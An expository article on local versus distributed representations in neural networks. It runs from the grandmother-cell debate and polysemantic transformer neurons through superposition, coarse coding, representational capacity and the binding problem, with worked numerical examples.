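# Distributed representations in neural networks and the limits of finding single-concept units

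## Units, activity patterns and two ways to represent a concept

An artificial neural network consists of many simple computing units with adjustable connections between them. A network that labels photographs or continues sentences must be in a different internal state when the input concerns a dog than when it concerns a bridge. Researchers call the part of that state that stands for the dog a representation of the concept "dog". A network can represent a concept in two basic ways. In a local representation, each concept has its own unit, which is active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise. In a distributed representation, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many concepts. The same distinction applies to brains, whose units are nerve cells.

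To find out what a trained network has learned, an observer can label its units one by one if the representation is local. In a distributed representation, a single unit responds to several concepts, so the observer has to work out which units to read together.

### Units, weights and layers

Hinton (1989) describes these networks as collections of simple, neuron-like elements, called units, that interact through weighted connections. A unit's output on a given input is a single number, its activation. The weight of a connection is a number too: a positive weight pushes the receiving unit's activation up, a negative one pushes it down, and the size of the weight sets how hard. A typical unit multiplies each incoming activation *x* by the weight *w* on its connection, adds up the products together with a constant *b* (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function *f*:

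*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

One common choice of *f*, called ReLU, leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose a unit has two incoming weights, 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.5. If only the first input is on, the total and the activation are both 1.5. If both inputs are on, the activation drops to 0.5. If only the second is on, the total is −1.5 and the activation is zero. During training, an automatic procedure changes the weights in many small steps to improve the network's final output. Nobody decides in advance what a unit in the middle of the network will respond to, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out.

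Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from earlier ones. A layer's activation vector is the list of all its units' activations on one input. This vector is a point in a space with one axis per unit, so a layer with six units has a six-dimensional space. Two inputs that produce nearly the same activations correspond to nearby points in that space.

A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units. To measure how strongly a direction is present, one multiplies each activation by that unit's weight and adds up the results. A single unit is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. Each unit in the formula above already performs this operation, because it computes a weighted sum of the layer below before applying *f*. A later unit can therefore respond to a combination of fifty activations as directly as to one. As far as this arithmetic goes, a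 concept does not need its own unit, though having one is convenient for a person inspecting the network.

### Where the neurons of a transformer sit

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token position from layer to layer. This vector is the residual stream, and it is best thought of as a running sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, write it out as follows, leaving aside some rescaling steps:

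*h*ₗ = *h*₀ + (everything that the blocks in layers 1 to *l* have added)

Here *h*₀ is the initial vector for the token and *h*ₗ is the stream after layer *l*. Each layer adds to the stream twice. An attention block brings in information from other token positions, and then a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms each position separately.

The units that researchers call neurons are inside the MLP block. The block works in two steps:

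*a* = σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁), then Δ*h* = *W*₂*a* + *b*₂

The weight matrix *W*₁ maps the stream vector *h* to a much longer vector, and the nonlinear function σ (ReLU in the original transformer) acts on each entry separately to produce *a*. The matrix *W*₂ then maps *a* back to the width of the stream, and the block adds the result to the running sum. An MLP neuron is one entry of *a*. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses this definition. Some models, including Llama 3, use a gated block that multiplies two such quantities together, but the neuron is still the number that goes into the final projection.

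One can also write the block's output as a sum over neurons, as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) does. Each neuron's input weights determine how strongly it activates on a given stream vector, and its output weights form a fixed vector that is added to the stream in proportion to the activation. This makes a neuron a natural thing to interpret, because one can ask what activates it and what it then contributes. Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion weights, has 17,408 neurons in each of its 64 layers, or about 1.1 million in total (Nordfors, 2026, *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*).

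There is less reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to represent single concepts, although one could inspect them one at a time too. As Barez and colleagues explain, σ acts on each MLP neuron separately, so each neuron's axis matters to the computation. No comparable operation singles out the axes of the residual stream. One could rotate the whole stream and adjust the surrounding weights to match, which would change the coordinates' values but leave the model's behaviour essentially unchanged. For this reason, researchers looking for single-concept units in transformers mostly examine MLP neurons.

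### Three concepts in two codes

Take a layer of six units, each either on (1) or off (0), that has to represent a chimpanzee, a gorilla and a hammer.

| Scheme | Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | chimpanzee | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local | gorilla | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local | hammer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distributed | chimpanzee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
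| Distributed | gorilla | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distributed | hammer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the local code, an observer who sees only unit 1 can tell whether a chimpanzee is present, because the unit is on when there is one and off otherwise. The observer cannot tell a gorilla from a hammer, because unit 1 is off for both. In *Distributed Representations*, a 1986 book chapter, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart grant that local codes are easy to understand and build, because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. They also suspect that this ease has led many people to assume, without much argument, that local codes are the best use of the hardware.

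Under the distributed code, unit 1 is on for both apes, so its activity distinguishes apes from hammers but not one ape from the other. The unit carries information about a class of things. English has a word for the class in this example, but a unit may also respond to a class that has no name.

Unit 3 of the distributed code is easier to mislabel. It is on for the chimpanzee and off for the gorilla and the hammer, so an observer who tested only these three things would label it "chimpanzee". But suppose the layer also represents a rope, with the pattern 001010. Unit 3 is then on for both chimpanzees and ropes, so the label is wrong, even though the unit responds to the first three things as it did before. Any claim that a unit stands for one thing therefore applies only to the things someone has tested.

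With the rope included, none of the six units picks out chimpanzees alone, but a direction still does. The activations of units 1, 2 and 3 add up to 3 for the chimpanzee, 2 for the gorilla, 1 for the rope and 0 for the hammer, so a cut-off at 2.5 separates the chimpanzee from everything else. A ReLU unit in the next layer would apply that cut-off if it had weights of 1 from those three units, weights of 0 from the others and a bias of −2.5. It would be active only for chimpanzees, making it a local representation of the chimpanzee one layer above a distributed one. The same network can thus contain both kinds of representation of the same concept, and which kind an observer finds may depend on the layer they examine.

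### Knowledge in the weights

The network stores only its connection strengths, not the patterns in the rows of the table. The connections re-create a pattern when a suitable input arrives. Hinton and colleagues write that "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere". McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter of the same 1986 book, contrast this with the usual models of memory, in which knowledge is a stored copy and remembering means fetching the copy.

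Even when every item has its own unit, the information about that item is stored in connections. McClelland and colleagues illustrate this with a small model of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. The model has one unit for each gang member, with excitatory connections in both directions between that unit and the units for the member's name, gang, age, education, marital status and occupation. Turning on the name unit for Lance activates Lance's own unit, which then activates the units for his properties. The model can also retrieve a name from properties. Turning on "Shark" and "in his 20s" activates the unit for Ken, the only member who fits both, and then the unit for his name. Ken's unit holds no copy of these facts, but one can identify the connections around it that store them. A distributed network has no particular set of connections for Ken, because each connection helps to re-create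 many patterns.

To study how a network's activity represents a concept such as gorillas, a researcher must give the network inputs that contain gorillas and enough other inputs for comparison. Every finding is limited by that choice of inputs. Reading the weights directly does not require choosing inputs, but a weight is informative only if one already knows something about the units it connects.

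### Where the question came from

Neuroscientists reached the question first. The term "grandmother cell" comes from a joking story that Jerry Lettvin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told his students around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 brain cells that respond only to a mother, however presented, and removes them all from the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. The patient still understands what a mother is but loses all idea of his own, and the surgeon goes on to study grandmother cells. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, found that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already proposed the idea seriously. Konorski's 1967 book, which Lettvin had not heard of, predicted "gnostic" neurons, each sensitive to some complex thing such as a face or a hand. People soon conflated the two ideas, and according to Barwich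 (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, it stayed unclear whether a grandmother cell was supposed to respond to one particular grandmother or to grandmothers in general. The opposing view, that a complex thing corresponds to a pattern over a whole population of cells, also went by several names. One was "distributed representation", and the 1986 chapter by Hinton and colleagues, which grew out of an earlier technical report by Hinton, used that name in its detailed case for using such patterns in artificial networks.

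### What a search for one unit can show

Forty years later, searches of trained networks have produced results of both kinds. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) tested the grandmother-cell idea on language models and found neurons in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, that each correspond to a particular entity. Suppressing such a neuron removed the model's knowledge of that entity, much like Portnoy's operation. The effect was weaker and less consistent in other model families. Nordfors looked for neurons that carry topics and abstract patterns in Qwen3.8-27B and found very few that serve only one; the great majority contribute to several. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to concepts with no evident connection, as unit 3 does to chimpanzees and ropes. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units.

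*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for single-concept units in a network trained on tables of data, treats the question of when a concept can be found in a single unit as still open in both neuroscience and artificial intelligence. A search can fail for several reasons. The concept may lie along a direction that involves many units of the layer, it may have its own unit in another layer, or the test inputs may not have activated it. The network may also not divide the world the way the searcher does. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that can be identified across different contexts, and they allow that some of a network's concepts have no natural description in human terms. A unit devoted to one of those concepts would seem to respond to a mix of unrelated things if someone checked it against a list of familiar human concepts.

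## What makes a representation distributed

The 1986 definition by Hinton and colleagues requires that many units represent each entity and that each unit help represent many entities. A code can meet one condition without the other. If three units activate for chimpanzees and nothing else, the code meets the first condition, but the units are three copies of one detector. If one unit responds equally to chimpanzees and hammers, and no other unit responds differently to them, the code meets the second condition, but the layer cannot distinguish the two.

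The six-unit code in the previous section only partly meets the conditions because, even with the rope included, unit 4 is on only for the gorilla and unit 6 only for the hammer. Most researchers would still call the code distributed. The definition gives no number for "many" and leaves open which entities to count. The choice of entities matters more.

### Local for letters, distributed for words

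Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, make the point with a well-known model of reading. The interactive activation model, which McClelland and Rumelhart published in 1981, has three layers. The bottom units detect strokes at each of four letter positions, the middle units detect particular letters at those positions, and each top unit stands for a whole word. Part of the middle layer responds to three words like this:

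| Word | T first | L first | I second | A second | M third | E fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| TAME | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each column stands for one letter in one position, so the layer is local for letters. The same layer is distributed for words, because each row has four active units and the unit for an initial T is active for both TIME and TAME. Whether the layer counts as local or distributed therefore depends on whether we are describing letters or words. The layer above it is local for words.

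Classifying a code by counting active units creates a similar puzzle. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, imagine a network with one unit per letter of the alphabet. Showing it one letter activates one unit, and showing it two letters activates two. By this count, the code has switched from local to distributed, although the network works exactly as before. They conclude that "local" and "distributed" should describe the representation of a particular stimulus, not a network as a whole. *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* (2000) similarly states that almost all representations have both local and distributed aspects, depending on which properties of the data one considers.

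In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton explains that "distributed" describes a many-to-many relationship between two types of representation, such as concepts and neurons. This is his reply to students who object that every representation is really local because every neuron must represent something. He compares the term to "moving". A seated train passenger is moving relative to the track but not relative to the seat. Similarly, a unit may stand for exactly one thing on one list and be part of the pattern for many things on another.

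### Other tests for a local unit

Researchers who defend local codes have often started from the single unit. The neuroscientist Simon Thorpe wrote in 1995 that one can interpret the activity of a local unit directly, but that a unit in a distributed code has no definite meaning until one knows the state of the others. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, quotes this and uses it as the only test, so that a unit is local if it has "meaning and interpretation" by itself. The interactive activation model is local at every level by this test, because each of its units has a label. Roy grants that many letter units represent each word and that each letter unit helps represent many words, but treats this as a property of the model and not of its units. By the same reasoning, Roy finds local representation throughout the brain, beginning with cells in the retina that respond to edges at a particular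 angle.

The problem with Roy's test is that its result depends on the observer's vocabulary. Spratling and Johnson use ASCII, the standard computer code for text, as a textbook case of a distributed code. It writes A as 1000001, B as 1000010, C as 1000011 and small a as 1100001. Among letters, the second digit is 1 for small letters and 0 for capitals, so it can be labelled "small letter". The last digit is 1 for A, C, E and every other letter in an odd place in the alphabet. That class can be described, but few people would call it a concept. If someone coined a word for it, the digit would become local by Roy's test, even though computers would still use the code in the same way. Spratling and Johnson also point out that some codes that everyone calls distributed consist of units for meaningful parts, as when the letter layer represents a word by its letters.

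They also argue that the range of inputs to which a unit responds can't distinguish local from distributed representations. A bit in an ASCII code is on for a set of different characters, just as a unit for the letter A is on for a set of different images, in various fonts and handwriting. The unit for A looks local only because people already regard those images as forms of one letter.

The psychologist Mike Page defines localist models more carefully in his localist manifesto of 2000, *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, by the presence of local representations, not the absence of distributed ones. Under the condition restated in Page (2017), *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, a model is localist for a type of entity, such as words, if every familiar example has at least one unit that responds to it maximally. Other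 words may activate that unit more weakly, and a word may have several units. The interactive activation model is therefore localist for words because of its top layer, regardless of how it represents letters. Page's opponents want models with no word units at all.

Maximal response is not enough to define a local code, however. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, and each gives a random activation to each of twenty faces. Each face will then produce the strongest response in about fifty units, and the chance that any face is left without one is negligible. Nobody would call this a local code. Page's definition excludes it by also requiring that the maximal activation act to indicate the detection of that specific face, in whatever sense matters for the task. Checking this requires knowing what the rest of the network does with the unit's output, which a recording of the unit does not show.

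The philosopher Tim van Gelder asked what distributed codes have in common. His 1991 analysis, described in the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations*, settled on shared resources. Two items are superposed if the same resources represent both. Van Gelder had first considered defining a distributed representation as one that is "extended", with many units for each item. That definition is too weak, since a layer could give each item its own group of units. The shared resources may be units, with different items as patterns over the same set, or weights, with many associations stored in one set of connections. In van Gelder's dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), the strongest case is a single state that represents many contents at once.

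Shared storage is a matter of degree, as van Gelder acknowledged, and the degree depends on what one counts as a resource. Under his definition, as under the 1986 one, three duplicate units that each represent only chimpanzees are not a distributed code. His definition is broader because it covers stored knowledge as well as activity. LibreTexts objects that it fails to distinguish neural networks from older symbolic theories, many of which also describe concepts as sets of shared features. The objection is fair if "distributed" is meant to distinguish one school of psychology from another, but the word can still describe how a code works.

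### Spread-out activity and spread-out knowledge

When the interactive activation model receives the word BLUR, the unit for BLUR becomes strongly active and the unit for BLUE becomes partly active, because the two words share three letters. A researcher recording the top layer would find that each word activates several units and each unit responds to several words. This would look like a distributed code for words, even though the layer has one unit per word by design.

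Plaut and McClelland note that the model's knowledge that TIME is a word is stored in the connections between the TIME unit and its letters, so removing that unit removes the knowledge. Activity can therefore spread over many units while the knowledge behind it stays local. They use this distinction to interpret a claim by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, whose 2009 defence of grandmother cells they were answering. Bowers had argued that the critical question is whether a neuron "codes for" more than one thing, not whether it "responds to" more than one. On their reading, Bowers was asking where knowledge is stored, whereas most researchers use "representation" to mean a pattern of activity, as the 1986 chapter does.

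Recording and removal thus provide evidence about different things. Suppressing entity neurons in Qwen2.5-7B gave researchers evidence about knowledge that they could not have got from the neurons' responses alone. But removal is also ambiguous, because knowledge may have to pass through a unit without being stored there. As an extreme example, Plaut and McClelland observe that the retina contains all the relevant information about a viewed object and is necessary for recognising it, yet cannot recognise anything without the visual areas that transform its signals.

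Page applies the same distinction to recordings from monkeys. In 1996 Abbott, Rolls and Tovée analysed the activity of 14 face-responsive cells in the temporal cortex and found that the number of faces one could identify from it grew exponentially with the number of cells. They concluded that the code was "truly distributed". Page disputes only the conclusion. In his example, a cell that stands for his great-aunt responds fairly strongly to a picture of his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to a picture of a professional wrestler. Its activity therefore helps an observer tell which of the two pictures is present, although the cell stands for neither person. With more such cells, the observer can distinguish more faces. Page reproduced the exponential growth in a simulated network that was localist by design, so the growth is not evidence for either a localist or a distributed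 code.

The same blurring occurs in semantic networks, an older kind of model with one unit per concept. In many of these, activity spreads from a concept's unit to the units for similar concepts, so thinking of a chimpanzee partly activates "gorilla" as well. Hinton and colleagues concede that this arrangement is hard to distinguish from a distributed one, and that the distinction almost disappears in models like the one of the Jets and the Sharks, where many units for individuals jointly determine the pattern over the property units. A concept's unit still serves as a "handle", a convenient place for the network to attach arbitrary facts, such as a name, and it helps the network's builder know what the parts stand for. Hinton and colleagues add that this understanding can be illusory if the network's behavior comes from the whole pattern of interacting influences.

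Redundant copies of a localist unit are harder to recognise in a recording than in a theoretical description. Most localist theories assume that several units represent each entity, partly so that losing one does little damage. If these units also respond weakly to similar entities, a recording shows many active units per entity and many entities per unit, as the 1986 definition requires. True duplicates have the same weights, so their activity rises and falls together on every input, while units in a distributed code respond differently to some inputs. Researchers can distinguish the two cases this way only if they present some of those inputs.

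Distributed representations are compatible with localisation on a larger scale. Damage to different parts of the brain has long been known to impair different abilities, and some people have taken this as evidence against distributed codes. Hinton and colleagues answer that a system needs separate modules for completely different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, and that the distributed patterns occur inside the modules. Two mental images are alternative patterns over the same units, while an image and a sentence use different units. They describe such a system as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Modules can also be divided by role, with one group of units for whoever performs an action and another for whatever undergoes it. A distributed pattern within each group then represents whatever fills that role.

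### How many units, and how unlike the things they respond to

A code is sparse if each entity activates only a small fraction of the units. Each unit in a sparse code can still serve many entities. Suppose a layer has *N* units and represents *M* entities, with *k* units active for each. There are *kM* pairings between an entity and an active unit, so the average unit is active for *kM*/*N* entities. With 1,000 units, 10,000 entities and 20 active units per entity, the average unit is active for 200 entities, even though each entity activates only two per cent of the units.

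Those 200 things may or may not have anything in common. Plaut and McClelland use "perplexity" to mean how unrelated the things that activate a neuron are. (In language models, perplexity instead measures how well the model predicts text.) They call a neuron with many apparently unrelated triggers "multiplex", which is close to what AI researchers now call "polysemantic". A code can be very sparse and still quite multiplex. For example, certain cells in the rodent hippocampus fire when the animal is in particular places, but the same cell may fire in completely different places in two highly similar environments.

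Bowers divided distributed codes into three types without separating these two properties. A dense code has many active units that each respond to unrelated things, a coarse code has many active units that each respond to similar things, and a sparse code has few active units that each respond to unrelated things. His scheme omits codes with few active units that each respond to related things, although such codes are possible. For example, a layer might have a handful of units active for each animal, including one that responds to apes and another that responds to things that climb. Plaut and McClelland prefer to treat sparsity and perplexity as separate, continuous scales.

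### Codes built from parts and codes that mix everything

Two codes can both use many units for each entity and many entities for each unit, yet differ greatly in how easily a person can read them. *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (Olah, 2023) shows this with coloured shapes, using examples Thorpe devised in 1989. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen coloured shapes. A local code has sixteen units, one for each combination. A code built from parts has eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a red square activates "red" and "square". A third code has four units and gives each coloured shape one of the units' sixteen on-off patterns, assigned without regard to colour or shape.

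Thorpe ranked such codes on one scale from local to distributed. Olah argues that the eight-unit and four-unit codes are different strategies, not different degrees of the same one. The eight-unit code works by composition. An observer who has learned eight labels can read any of the sixteen patterns, and a later unit needs only one weight to respond to everything red. The four-unit code uses what Olah calls maximal superposition. A weighted sum generally cannot pick out a colour or a shape, and an observer has to learn the sixteen patterns one by one.

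Composition has a price. Suppose a later unit should come on for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. In the eight-unit code, its weights from "black", "white", "circle" and "triangle" and its threshold *θ* would have to satisfy

*w*(black) + *w*(circle) > *θ* and *w*(white) + *w*(triangle) > *θ*

*w*(black) + *w*(triangle) ≤ *θ* and *w*(white) + *w*(circle) ≤ *θ*

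Adding the two conditions in the first line makes the sum of all four weights greater than 2*θ*. Adding the two in the second makes the same sum at most 2*θ*, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions. A local code avoids this problem because the later unit can take its input from the two combinations it needs. Hinton and colleagues describe the same obstacle for a code that represents points on a plane by separate units for the horizontal and vertical positions, and connect it to what they call the binding problem. If a yellow triangle and a blue circle appear together, the units for both colours and both shapes become active. A blue triangle with a yellow circle would produce the identical pattern, so the activity does not specify which colour belongs to which shape.

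A code can also mix the two strategies. In one of Thorpe's examples, units A and B together represent green, and units D and E together represent a square, while each of these units also helps to represent other colours or shapes. No unit has a single meaning, but the sum of A and B still represents green. This is superposition in the sense used in the previous section, because the directions for different features share units. Olah explains that superposition relies on sparsity. If any mixture of features could occur, every pattern of activity would already have a meaning, and none would be left for further features. Because most features are absent most of the time, many patterns go unused, and a network can use them to represent other features.

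Van Gelder uses "superposition" more broadly than Olah does, so the term means different things in the two literatures. Under van Gelder's definition, the eight-unit code is already superposed to some degree, because the "red" unit helps represent four different coloured shapes. In Olah's terms, the code has composition but no superposition.

A code can also look distributed because its axes have been rotated. If a layer has a separate unit for each feature, rotating its axes turns every feature into a weighted combination of units but leaves the features as separate as before.

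### Whether distributed codes must be dense or unreadable

The eight-unit code satisfies the 1986 definition for coloured shapes, and it is easy to interpret. "Distributed" therefore does not mean "uninterpretable", although some of the literature suggests that it does. Roy quotes Jeffrey Elman, a pioneer of networks that process sentences, as writing in 1995 that examining single hidden units in a distributed representation typically yields no interpretable information. Because Elman wrote "typically", his statement is an observation about trained networks. Thorpe made it a matter of definition the same year by saying that one cannot interpret the units of a distributed code individually.

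Bowers goes further and treats the use of dense, hard-to-read codes as a central claim of parallel distributed processing (PDP), the research programme to which the 1986 chapter belongs. In the 2009 article he argued that finding sparse, coarse or local codes in many PDP models would falsify this claim. In *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (2017), he argues that such codes have now been found. He defines the theory by the claim that all knowledge is in a distributed format, and cites dozens of studies of deep networks that found units highly selective for familiar categories.

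Plaut and McClelland deny that PDP made the claim about density. They say it takes no position on how many units should be active for an entity or on how similar the things that activate one unit should be. Its principle is that representations should be discovered through learning instead of stipulated. They also expect density to vary with the task. Training tends to produce denser activity when similar inputs need similar outputs, which helps the network to generalise. If similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as with words and faces, it tends to produce sparser activity, which keeps items from interfering with one another. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, so if it responds to one pattern it will tend to respond to similar ones, and training has to build larger weights to overcome that tendency.

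The reply is convincing about the definition, since neither of the 1986 conditions concerns density or readability, but it makes the theory harder to test. If learning can produce representations of any density, finding a few very selective units cannot refute PDP, and the dispute has to be settled by whether the knowledge of each item is shared across many connections. Bowers argues from the principle of discovery that if networks find the representations that suit their tasks, and some find local ones, then local codes must have computational advantages under some conditions. The units' response function appears to be one of those conditions. Berkeley and colleagues, whom Bowers credits with the first single-unit recordings in PDP networks, found some local representations in networks of units with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) response, but none in networks of the more usual S-shaped (sigmoid)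 units.

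## How many concepts a set of units can hold

The number of units active for each item, which Plaut and McClelland leave to training, also affects how many items a layer can represent. Take 100 units, each either on or off. A local code has room for 100 items, one per unit. If every item has exactly five active units, the number of available patterns is the number of ways to choose five units from 100:

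(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520

If any pattern will do, there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

The local code does so badly because its units are almost always off. Hinton and colleagues measure the waste in bits. A unit that is on with probability *q* conveys on average

−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

bits, which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the unit is on half the time. In a local code for 100 equally common items, each unit is on 1% of the time and conveys about 0.08 bits. With five active units per item, the figure rises to 0.29.

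Units with graded activations have more than two states, but counting their patterns requires a limit on precision, since a single number with unlimited decimal places could encode any amount of information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives a general upper bound of (1 + 2*R*/δ)ⁿ distinguishable patterns for *n* units, where each activation lies between −*R* and *R* and two values must differ by at least δ to count as different.

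### Several items at once

These totals assume that the layer represents one item at a time. Suppose that units 1 and 2 represent a dog, units 3 and 4 a bridge, and units 2 and 3 a rope. When a dog and a bridge appear together, all four units come on, and the pattern for the rope is there too. Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988), in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, call such an intruder a ghost. They studied codes that give each item a random set of units of a fixed size and count the item as present if its whole set is on. When they allowed a 1% chance of a ghost and chose the best set size, the number of items that *n* units could handle, with *s* items present at once, was roughly

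0.0086 × e^(0.468 *n*/*s*)

For 100 units, this gives about 51,000 items if three are present together, 1,000 if four are, and 100 if five are. The local code also holds 100 items, so the random code holds no more than the local one when five items are present. The local code can also represent all 100 items together without ghosts.

Superposition relies on sparsity because a layer can store more features when fewer of them occur together. Olah roughly estimates that a layer of *n* on/off units can store only *n* features if they combine freely, but that this number grows exponentially with *n* if no two features ever occur together.

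### Why distinct patterns are not enough

A pattern is useful only if later units can respond to it. A later unit can detect one particular pattern with a weight of 1 from each unit that is on in the pattern, a weight of −1 from each of the others, and a threshold just below the number of units that are on in the pattern. No other pattern reaches the threshold, so this works for any of the 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. Making one unit respond to a whole class of patterns is harder.

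Hinton and colleagues illustrate this with the words "wig" and "leg" and the non-words "weg" and "lig". If the layer has one unit for each letter in each position, all four strings have different patterns, but no set of weights makes a single later unit respond only to the two words. The proof is the same as the earlier one for black circles and white triangles. Each of the letters W, L, I and E occurs in one word and one non-word, so no letter on its own indicates whether a string is a word. Adding a unit for "wi" and another for "le" solves the problem without requiring a unit for each whole word.

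How often does this kind of failure happen? Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways in which a unit with *n* adjustable weights can sort *P* patterns into two classes. Call this number *S*(*P*, *n*), and assume that the patterns have no special alignment with one another. When a new pattern arrives, every existing sorting can continue with the new pattern on at least one side. It can go on either side only if the boundary between the classes can pass exactly through the new pattern, a requirement that uses up one weight's worth of freedom. Therefore

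*S*(*P* + 1, *n*) = *S*(*P*, *n*) + *S*(*P*, *n* − 1)

The number of ways a unit with *n* weights can sort *P* patterns is twice the number of ways to choose fewer than *n* things from *P* − 1. For two weights and four patterns, that is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 2⁴ = 16 possible sortings. A unit can carry out exactly half of the possible sortings when there are twice as many patterns as weights. If it has many weights, this proportion falls steeply as the number of patterns passes that point. A unit with 100 weights can carry out nearly every sorting of 150 patterns but fewer than one in a thousand sortings of 250, according to the approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

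Although 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, a single later unit can sort only about 200 of them into arbitrary classes. With a local code, the 100 units represent 100 items, which a later unit can sort in any way, so the distributed code is better by a factor of about two. Its advantage is larger only when the classes that later units must distinguish match the overlaps between the patterns.

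### Coarse coding

Position in space has this structure, because nearby points usually call for similar responses. Hinton and colleagues consider a layer that represents the position of a dot in a square. A local code divides the square into small zones with one unit each. With 100 units, the zones form a 10 × 10 grid, so the code can distinguish ten positions along each side. In *k* dimensions, its accuracy grows only as the *k*th root of the number of units. A million units covering a six-dimensional space would distinguish ten values per dimension.

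Coarse coding uses large, overlapping zones. In a simple case, each of *n* units responds when a dot is inside its circle of radius *r*, and the circles' centres are scattered at random. As the dot moves along a straight line, the pattern of active units changes every time the dot enters or leaves a circle. Accuracy is the number of changes over a fixed distance. The line crosses a circle only if the circle's centre lies within *r* of the line, in a strip of width 2*r*. The number of centres in this strip is proportional to both *n* and *r*, so accuracy is too.

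In a square with sides of length 1, ignoring the edges, about 20 of 100 circles of radius 0.1 have their centres in the strip. The dot crosses about 40 boundaries, compared with ten zones in the grid. If the radius doubles, the dot crosses about 80 boundaries.

In *k* dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder of radius *r* around the line. Its length is fixed and its cross-section has *k* − 1 dimensions, so the accuracy *a* follows

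*a* ∝ *n* × *r*^(*k* − 1)

Doubling the radius doubles accuracy in two dimensions and multiplies it by 2⁵ = 32 in six. Hinton and colleagues give six as the number of dimensions for a short edge in three-dimensional space, which has an orientation as well as a position. In his lecture, Hinton explains the formula by noting that a code changes only at the boundaries of its zones, and a large zone has more boundary than a small one. In one dimension, a larger radius doesn't improve accuracy, because an interval has two ends however long it is.

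A unit with a vague response can therefore still be part of an accurate code. Cells in the visual system can have large receptive fields, meaning that they respond to large regions of the visual field. Neuroscientists often interpret these large fields as a step towards recognising an object wherever it appears. Hinton and colleagues point out that they would also help to locate a feature precisely.

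The method breaks down when dots are crowded, because each circle then contains several of them and different arrangements produce the same pattern. Coarse coding therefore gives high accuracy for isolated dots but poor resolution of dots close together. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest that a circle should be about as wide as the distance between dots present at the same time.

### The binding problem

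A layer can locate a dot with fewer units if one group of units represents its horizontal position and another its vertical position. With 50 units in each group, the layer distinguishes 50 positions in each direction. But two dots at once create the same binding problem as two coloured shapes, because the pattern doesn't indicate which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. A conventional computer avoids this problem by storing the two coordinates of each dot side by side in memory. A network could avoid it by having one unit for each combination of positions, but it would then need 2,500 units instead of 100.

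However, the units for combinations need not be local. In *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, O'Reilly and Busby take three colours and three shapes, with one unit for each, and show the layer two objects that differ in both colour and shape. There are 18 such displays but only nine patterns of activity, because the same units are on when the two objects swap colours. Adding one unit that turns on for a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle separates all 18, though anyone who inspected that unit alone would call it polysemantic, since its three triggers share neither a colour nor a shape.

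O'Reilly and Busby also trained a network to answer questions about the identity, location and relative position of two objects. The network had 200 hidden units, and there were 62,400 possible displays. After training on about a quarter of the displays, it correctly answered roughly 95% of questions about familiar objects in new places. Many of its hidden units responded to combinations of features. O'Reilly and Busby do not think such units are enough for the brain, and they expect that it also relies on attention to one object at a time.

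A network might also bind things by attaching the same arbitrary tag to each. *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses proposals that use "ID" vectors as tags, and warns that such a vector may have no interpretation in terms of the input. Someone searching for concepts might find one and be unable to label it.

### Words with unrelated meanings

In a distributed code, similar patterns tend to have similar effects. This works well for representing dots in a plane, but it seems to rule out arbitrary pairings, such as those between spellings and meanings. "Cat" and "car" share two letters, but their meanings have little in common. A local code can handle such pairings because each word has its own unit, which can connect to any meaning. Hinton and colleagues chose arbitrary pairings as the hardest case for a distributed code and calculated how often it would make errors.

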